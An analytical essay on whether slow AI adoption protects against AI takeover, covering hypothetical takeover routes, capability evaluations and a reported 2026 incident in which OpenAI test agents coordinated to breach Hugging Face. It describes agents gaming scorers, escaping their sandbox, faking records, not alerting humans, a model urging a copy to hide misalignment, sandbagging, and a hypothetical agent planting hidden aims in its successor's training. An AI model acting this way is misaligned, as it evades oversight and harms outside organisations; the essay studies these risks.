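Suppose that by 2035 one developer's AI agents handle purchasing, hiring and payments for most large firms. The agents start to favour suppliers that use the same agents, and they advise managers that replacing the agents would be too expensive. By the time managers become suspicious, few people at these firms remember how to do the work, and the firms they would ask for help have the same problem.

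Inertia would probably prevent a takeover before the end of 2030 if it depended on organisations handing over important work to AI. That would take thousands of separate decisions, and most firms that use AI still use it to help people with tasks they already did. Every firm that held back would also keep staff and records that others could use to recover. The argument that organisations will trust AI only gradually is also most convincing here, since thousands of firms would have years in which to notice something wrong and warn each other.

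Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one exception. A single company might be so large that its AI agent controls almost every consumer device, and one failure could then be catastrophic. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents. It would also remove much of the protection that inertia provides, because a supplier whose product every firm already uses can change what that product does in a single update. Customers would have to act to refuse the change, which slow organisations often fail to do.

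### Power handed over by a few governments or militaries

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because they thought its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics needed a deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay mostly about the economy, but an argument that leaves out armed forces can't show that a takeover would have to wait for slow adopters, because armed forces already hold the kind of power a takeover would require.

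The American military has taken up AI quickly in 2026. Its main chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In September, the Pentagon official James Mazol told a conference that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before the present administration took office. He estimated that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had since used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). His total was probably out of date, because *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already reported 1.7 million users in July, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared two days after he spoke.

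Much of this use is ordinary office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked the platform for memos, slides and award recommendations, and that some doubted it could do much more. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reply about doctors also applies to soldiers, since having two million users does not mean that the military uses the platform to make decisions about force. But staff have also created more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform, and the Pentagon plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

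Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, is much closer to the use of force. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and other data to help commanders find and choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about one target every four minutes. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), officials put the first four days at more than 2,000 targets, or about one every three minutes.

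These numbers come from officials who want to expand the programme, and they don't show how much any decision depended on AI. There were enough users that a team could have spent hours on each target. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their essay that people who have to approve every action of an automated system may end up as a rubber stamp. That is more likely when there is a target every few minutes. In April 2025 they also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. They had set military AI aside, so Maven is consistent with what they wrote, but it is a counterexample if their observation is applied to takeover risk in general.

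The Pentagon is still slow in other ways. It started the project behind Maven in 2017, so the sudden growth of 2026 followed nine years of work. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the department has cut the time needed to choose a supplier from months to days, but that permission to run new software can still take 18 months. Edwards reports that the department is also testing AI agents on parts of this approval process, which would speed it up by giving AI some of the work of checking AI. Both Stanley and Mazol also complain of a shortage of computing capacity, which reorganising can't fix quickly.

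Rules set by suppliers haven't slowed the Pentagon much either, because it can turn to a less cautious supplier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doesn't allow customers to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, and it accused the Pentagon of breaking these rules. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that decision on 25 September and that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic in Maven.

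Civilian agencies are further behind. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses of AI across the American government, excluding defence and some intelligence work. Most were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Part of the increase came from changes in reporting, as NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

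In a hypothetical takeover by this route, two countries at war both let AI systems direct their drones, because a drone that waits for an officer's decision gets shot down. One country's system also writes the damage reports that commanders use to judge it. It exaggerates its success and warns that any pause would lose the war. The commanders give it control of air defences, then of ammunition and fuel.

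Inertia would do little to stop the first of these decisions, since commanders under attack have strong reasons to skip trials. Stanley has also said, in reply to calls to slow AI development, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Inertia might stop the later ones, because a system that commands drones still needs people to fuel, repair and load them, and people who run the depots by hand can refuse. Stanley says the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its logistics and supply chains. That weakness is a drawback in a long war, but it would make it easier for people to take power back from an AI system.

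### A start inside an AI company

AI companies have fewer reasons to adopt AI slowly than almost anyone else. As Alexander points out, they understand the technology and face little regulation. They also don't have to buy it, and they use their own systems before the public can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI arise mainly at deployment, but internal deployment blurs the difference between building a system and deploying it. A model that writes code on its developer's network is already deployed inside an organisation with a great deal of power over AI.

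The usual measure of adoption is the share of code that AI writes. Alexander quotes the chief executive of Microsoft, who said in 2025 that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. If firms in general adopted AI that quickly, the historical comparison with electric motors would be of little use.

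These shares come from companies that sell AI coding tools, and they measure how much of the work AI does more than how much authority it has. An engineer who reads and approves each change still has control, even if she writes none of the code. The situation is more worrying if AI writes so much code that she can no longer read it properly, or if the company lets AI approve changes as well. A company could therefore lose control at 50% if nobody checked the important code, even though another could go from 80% to 100% and keep it.

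Suppose a developer's agents write most of its code and run experiments overnight. One agent adds a few lines to the software that trains the next model, so that the new model will share the agent's hidden aims. It puts them among thousands of routine changes, and nobody notices. Some months later, the company tests the new model, finds that it behaves well, and releases it.

Careful review inside the company could prevent this, but slow decision-making in the rest of the economy would not, because no other organisation has to make any decision. Afterwards, slow adoption would protect people who had never signed up for the company's products, but existing customers, who had already run their trials with an earlier model, might receive the new one as an ordinary update.

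Even so, a system that controls the training of its successor has not taken over anything outside the company. It would still need customers or governments to give it power, or it would have to break into other networks. Alexander thinks sufficiently advanced systems would remove such obstacles themselves, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its own design wouldn't remove them. They are right about some of these limits, such as the need to build power stations. They are less clearly right about limits that depend on people's decisions, because a more capable system might be better at persuading people.

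The first stage of this route therefore hardly depends on other organisations adopting AI, though the later stages may depend on it heavily. How much protection slow adoption still offers at those stages depends mostly on what AI systems can do by then, and on whether automated AI research improves them quickly.

### A system that nobody adopted

In a 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI. This concession matters most for this route. They base their argument about misuse instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance). They had human attackers in mind, and the concession applies to only part of what a misaligned system would have to do.

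Suppose an agent in a security test gets onto the internet and copies itself to servers it rents with stolen card numbers. Over several months it breaks into hospitals, small electricity companies and town councils. It changes nothing at first, and nobody knows it is there.

Their concession applies to the break-ins. A stolen password works whether a person or a program enters it. Graduated trust has no role, because nobody in the hospital decided to trust the AI system with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this in their original essay. They treat an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a misalignment risk, and the main protections they propose against misalignment are better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure, the same as against human attackers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company during a test, although the company could still shut them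 down.

In some ways an escaped system would be worse off than a human criminal, who can close his laptop and hide for a year. The system needs powerful computers all the time, and somebody has to pay for them. Its developer knows what it is and has good reason to look for it, and anyone who finds a copy can switch it off. But the system can run in many places at once, and if it starts inside a company's network, it may already have passwords that a criminal would have to steal.

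A takeover by a system that no organisation had adopted could start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and leave unmonitored. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that these models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. If so, securing the closed models would delay this route by only months, unless the gap widens.

The concession applies less well to what happens after the break-ins. An attacker who wants to do harm succeeds if a hospital closes for a week, but a takeover requires power that people can't take back, and hospitals recover from cyberattacks. To keep its power, the system would need electricity, repairs, and people who did what it asked. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, but the system might not need to do that. It could pay people, who would be acting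 in their own interests as far as they knew, or take remote jobs under a false name. A firm that hired it remotely might then give an AI system access to its network without knowing that it had adopted one.

Slow adoption would help somewhat at this point, because a company with no AI agents is a less useful target. An intruder that takes over an agent gets its permissions, which might include making payments or changing machine settings. But this protection is limited, because an intruder doesn't need the company to be using AI already. Most hospitals and electricity companies connected their systems to computer networks long ago, and those connections are often all an intruder needs.

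Kapoor and Narayanan put their hopes in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They point out that for years software has been better than people at finding some kinds of security flaw, that the tools were free to everyone, and that defenders gained more from them than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. When viruses first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect another difficult period with AI. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. To become more resilient, those organisations would have to find money, test their systems and fix what they found, and many of them are slow at all three.

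## What present AI systems cannot yet do that a takeover would require

Since people can recover from a break-in, an AI system would need more than hacking skills to take over. It would need at least these abilities:

- working for weeks or months without a person correcting it
- getting through many steps without a mistake that ruins the plan
- acquiring money and computing power
- continuing to run while people try to stop it
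- coordinating many copies of itself
- acting in the physical world, through machines or through people who do what it asks

Some routes to a takeover require fewer of these abilities than others. For example, a system that starts inside an AI company already runs on the company's computers, while one that nobody adopted would have to find its own. Researchers have measured the first ability much more thoroughly than the rest, so a missing result for one of the others may mean only that nobody has published a good test.

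### Long tasks

The best-known measure of AI models' ability to complete long tasks autonomously is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

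$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 16 hours. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

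Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested early in 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, according to The Decoder. At 80% success, the horizon was only three or four hours; Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four. The drop was proportionally larger for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. Its horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

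A programmer can get a lot of use from a model that fails half the time, because she can throw away the bad attempts. A system trying to take over might not be able to do that, so the time horizons at higher success rates matter more. Extrapolating a curve that passes through 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% gives about 50 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

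The evidence on long software tasks shows a narrowing gap, but long work that calls for judgement seems to be harder for AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A plan to gain power over a government would require many decisions that no program can mark right or wrong, such as which official to approach first. Weak judgement may well be a real limit, though two tasks are a small sample.

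### Why the latest horizons are not robust

METR warns that its older task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so the estimate for a very capable model depends on a few results. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper bound.

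Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run in the same basic setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
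|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | none published |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

It isn't obvious that cheating should count as a failure when the question is about takeover. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting round restrictions, which a takeover would also require.

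The problems also affect shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This explains some of the steep growth in the earlier part of METR's chart.

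The measurements are still fairly reliable for ranking models released a year apart, though not for determining the exact horizon of the newest one. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

### Reliability over many steps

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step plan only 0.6% of the time if any mistake ends it.

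If the system can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing the plan is then 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78%, even though the system is no more capable than before.

This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first, which METR's results give some reason to doubt. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results. If a plan needed ten steps drawn at random from all the tasks in this range, the chance that it included none that GPT-5 always failed would be under 2%, and retrying would not raise it. A system that could identify its own weaknesses could pick a different plan.

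It could also repeat the whole attempt. If an attempt has a 1% chance of working and a system makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Unreliability therefore protects people only if failures cost the system something or somebody notices them. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt works, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop the system for good. If the system keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of eventual success is

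$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

If an AI system has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and can keep trying until it is caught, it eventually succeeds about 50% of the time when people catch one failure in 100. It succeeds 17% of the time when they catch one in 20, and 2% of the time when they catch half. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the danger even if the system remains just as capable.

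The unreliability of present AI systems is probably a better protection against the last stages of a takeover than against the first. In the early stages, a failed attempt often does little to set the attacker back. An intruder that can't get into one hospital's computers can try another hospital, and the first may never find out. But somebody would almost certainly notice a failed attempt to seize a country's air defences, and the AI system would be unlikely to get hundreds more attempts.

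### Money, computing power and survival

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used RepliBench to test whether AI systems could copy themselves onto other computers. RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks, such as renting servers, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and passing the identity checks that financial companies require. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest version of each task, it reached that success rate in only 9 groups. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

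Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the tasks separately, so the study doesn't measure the chance of completing all of them in sequence. The results are evidence that the gap had partly closed by 2025, but the model is now old, and they don't show how much of the gap remains.

Running costs may be a bigger obstacle than renting the first server. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An escaped system that used as much as the 90th-percentile researcher would need about $8 million a year at the same prices. It could spend less by stealing computing power or running a smaller model, but theft would give people another reason to look for it, and a smaller model would probably be less capable.

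An AI attempting a takeover would also have to spend money well. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget below which an AI agent produces more improvement than a human worker for the same money. On larger budgets, the human produces more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already been improving for almost two years. METR estimated that people had spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% of improvement. With up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

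METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models might do better. But this is still one of the clearer signs of a limit, because a system trying to improve itself in hiding would also have to turn a growing budget into new ideas, and the models in the trial gained less and less from additional spending.

### Working against resistance

The UK AI Security Institute has also built a simulated company network to test whether AI systems can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. If all the steps were equally hard, that success rate would imply about a 96% chance of passing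 each one, counting any retries.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The result is therefore good evidence that AI systems are getting closer to the break-in skills a takeover would require, but rather weak evidence about what would happen once somebody noticed the intrusion.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, has gone further at finding ways to break into computer systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it scored 100% on a test of building exploits (programs that use a security flaw). OpenAI also says that during testing it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. It would now be hard to argue that a lack of hacking ability prevents AI systems from taking over in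 the near term.

Keeping access to a company's systems is a separate problem from gaining it. A company that discovers an intruder can disconnect machines, change passwords and restore its data from backups, and the intruder has to respond to each of these while losing some of its access. Public tests measure very little of this ability. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol offers indirect evidence. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour. The incidents show that the model sometimes failed to hide its misbehaviour, but nobody can count the times it succeeded.

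### Copies, people and machines

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that none of METR's original tasks involves other agents, so we can learn almost nothing about coordination from them. But the attack on Hugging Face in July involved hundreds of agents, so AI systems can evidently work together on something nobody asked for. METR also mentions an incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

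A plan is harder to keep secret when many copies of a model know it. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of giving the plan away, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Copies of one model might be more reliable accomplices than people because they could share the same aims. But they might be less reliable because a developer who catches one can study it and look for the same behaviour in the rest. Researchers have mostly not measured how well copies would coordinate in secret.

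There is even less evidence on physical action. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at fields beyond software, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A model that can do a 16-hour software task might manage only minutes of some other kind of work. We can't tell from METR's software results whether an AI system could keep a power station running, and the lack of a result is not evidence that it couldn't.

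Paying people to do physical work would require a system to deal with suppliers, send instructions and keep accounts. On tests of related skills, Astra scored 72.6% at operating a computer but only 41.4% at automating an office process with several steps. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks between August and October. These were honest messages inside a company that had asked for them, so the figure does not measure whether an agent could persuade a stranger to guard a building full of servers without telling him why.

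### What developers and their reviewers conclude

Official judgements still mostly hold that present systems fall short, but they have become narrower during 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only early signs of the relevant abilities. Four months later, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR tested capability more than alignment because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR warns that the public shouldn't rely on it as formal oversight.

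In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating does not measure the other abilities a takeover would require.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks the company has already crossed it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check that assessment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The threshold concerns the speed of AI progress, so crossing it would not mean that a model could take over, but claims about what models can't do would go out of date sooner.

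In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit arguments that a model could not do serious harm on its own. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people are monitoring it. DeepMind uses test results to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks at least one of these abilities.

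*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a review by six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praise the safety case's clarity but dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its faulty code sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases the damage came from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls, though neither company was hiding anything.

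Knight Capital's loss was less than the $1 billion that the reviewers use as one measure of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim that severe harm requires stealth. It is weaker evidence against the same claim about takeover, because people repaired the computers and CrowdStrike gained no power by crashing them. A system that wanted to keep power would have to stay hidden or be strong enough to survive discovery, so stealth is a more plausible requirement for takeover than for severe harm.

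The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and a model's access could differ greatly between the two. They point out that a model too weak to do much harm itself could damage the company's safety systems, or staff could let those systems decay by relying on it too much. A more capable successor could then exploit the weakened systems. The current model's limits therefore offer less protection if it is helping to build the defences against its successor.

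### Do the tests understate or overstate ability?

A poor score can reflect the test setup as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, while the same model scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Developers and hackers keep improving the software around a model after its release, so a score from release day is closer to a lower bound than a maximum of what the model can do.

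A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to check GPT-5's written reasoning for this, and concludes that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. Such a check works only if the written reasoning reveals deliberate underperformance. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about being evaluated, and said that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists sandbagging among the problems that users of a newer OpenAI model have to worry about.

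Critics of benchmarks think the tests overstate what AI systems can do. Witkin goes too far in arguing that METR's tasks are so artificial that we can learn almost nothing from them about real work, but he takes from METR's own paper three differences that matter a lot for takeover risk. A computer scores every task, mistakes rarely have consequences, and few tasks require a model to use a scarce resource carefully. A takeover attempt would differ from the tests in all three ways. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

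Data from inside AI companies supports the critics. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. Naam calculates from such data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

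Part of that difference arises because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the benchmark horizons by ten still leaves them three or four times too long. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools, so those problems don't explain the rest of the difference.

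Both objections can be right. Tests can understate what a model could do at its best, with a better setup or more tries, and also overstate what it does reliably in ordinary work. For a break-in, the best attempt matters most, since one success may be enough. Running a country's power supply while people try to take it back would depend on reliable day-to-day performance, and the internal data from OpenAI and Google is more relevant to that than a benchmark record.

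Even that data may not fully apply to a takeover. Mowshowitz writes that the newer Astra model can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A system pursuing its own aims wouldn't need to work that out. It would still need to plan well and notice when work that looked finished was wrong, and OpenAI's agents are still unreliable at both.

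## What the incidents of 2026 show

AI agents broke into real organisations several times in 2026, although none had adopted them. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators each published an account.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had a practice program to break into and one specified flaw to use. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for another way to pass, and found that they could leave each other notes on a server that supplied them with software.

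Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

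The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets there, gained administrator privileges on one computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

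Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but most of them had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some external process probably killed them, so the biggest setback to the attack may have been an accident.

The trouble inside OpenAI continued for another week. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind. The keys still worked after the earlier agents' runs had been ended, and the new agents used them to regain administrator access to the software server.

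### What the agents were trying to do

In a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that it was cheating, but think most agents were trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal answers. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

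The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they didn't submit them because they assumed a second check would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get round this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores without attacking anyone.

That is fairly good evidence that weak judgement still limits these systems. The agents could coordinate a large intrusion, but they misunderstood their own situation. They also looked for a general way to fool the scorer and, as far as the investigators could see, never found one. A system with judgement this poor would probably have trouble holding power for long.

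The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access because it considered this social engineering.

None of the agents alerted a human. An AI-assisted search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting the others, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one report. The true chance per agent was therefore probably below 0.25%, but this estimate is uncertain because the agents influenced each other and some saw no obvious way to reach a person. A plan may be easier to keep secret among many copies of an AI than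 it sounds if none of them is inclined to report it.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. This is stronger cooperation than earlier capability tests had measured. It is also some evidence that the agents lacked a strong drive to keep running, since several accepted that an experiment might end their run.

Concealment was common but limited. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer and security checks, very rarely about fooling people. Wijk and colleagues warn that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but can't rule them out.

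Their investigation also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both, which could take weeks or months. These are the most important questions for takeover risk, because an agent that breaks rules only when its task is impossible is much less dangerous than one that would break them for many reasons.

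### Who noticed, and when

The first signs came two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the software server asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time a team inside OpenAI saw both the notes and the forbidden access.

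On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic then crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the access the agents had gained, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as several missed warnings.

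Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents had done it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when its staff found stolen credentials during their own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and were told that it already had.

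| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First note asking other agents for help (12 May) | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach (20 July) | 69 |
| Alarm traced to the hacking test (27 June) | OpenAI blocks the test from running (20 July) | 23 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | Hugging Face locks them out (13 July) | 2 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | Hugging Face tells the public (16 July) | 5 |
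| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | OpenAI tells the public it was responsible (21 July) | 10 |

Slow organisations gave no protection in this case, because Hugging Face never had to decide whether to trust the agents. OpenAI's slowness mattered most, since it had several chances to stop them before 11 July. Hugging Face also lost time because the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, as they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, according to Platformer.

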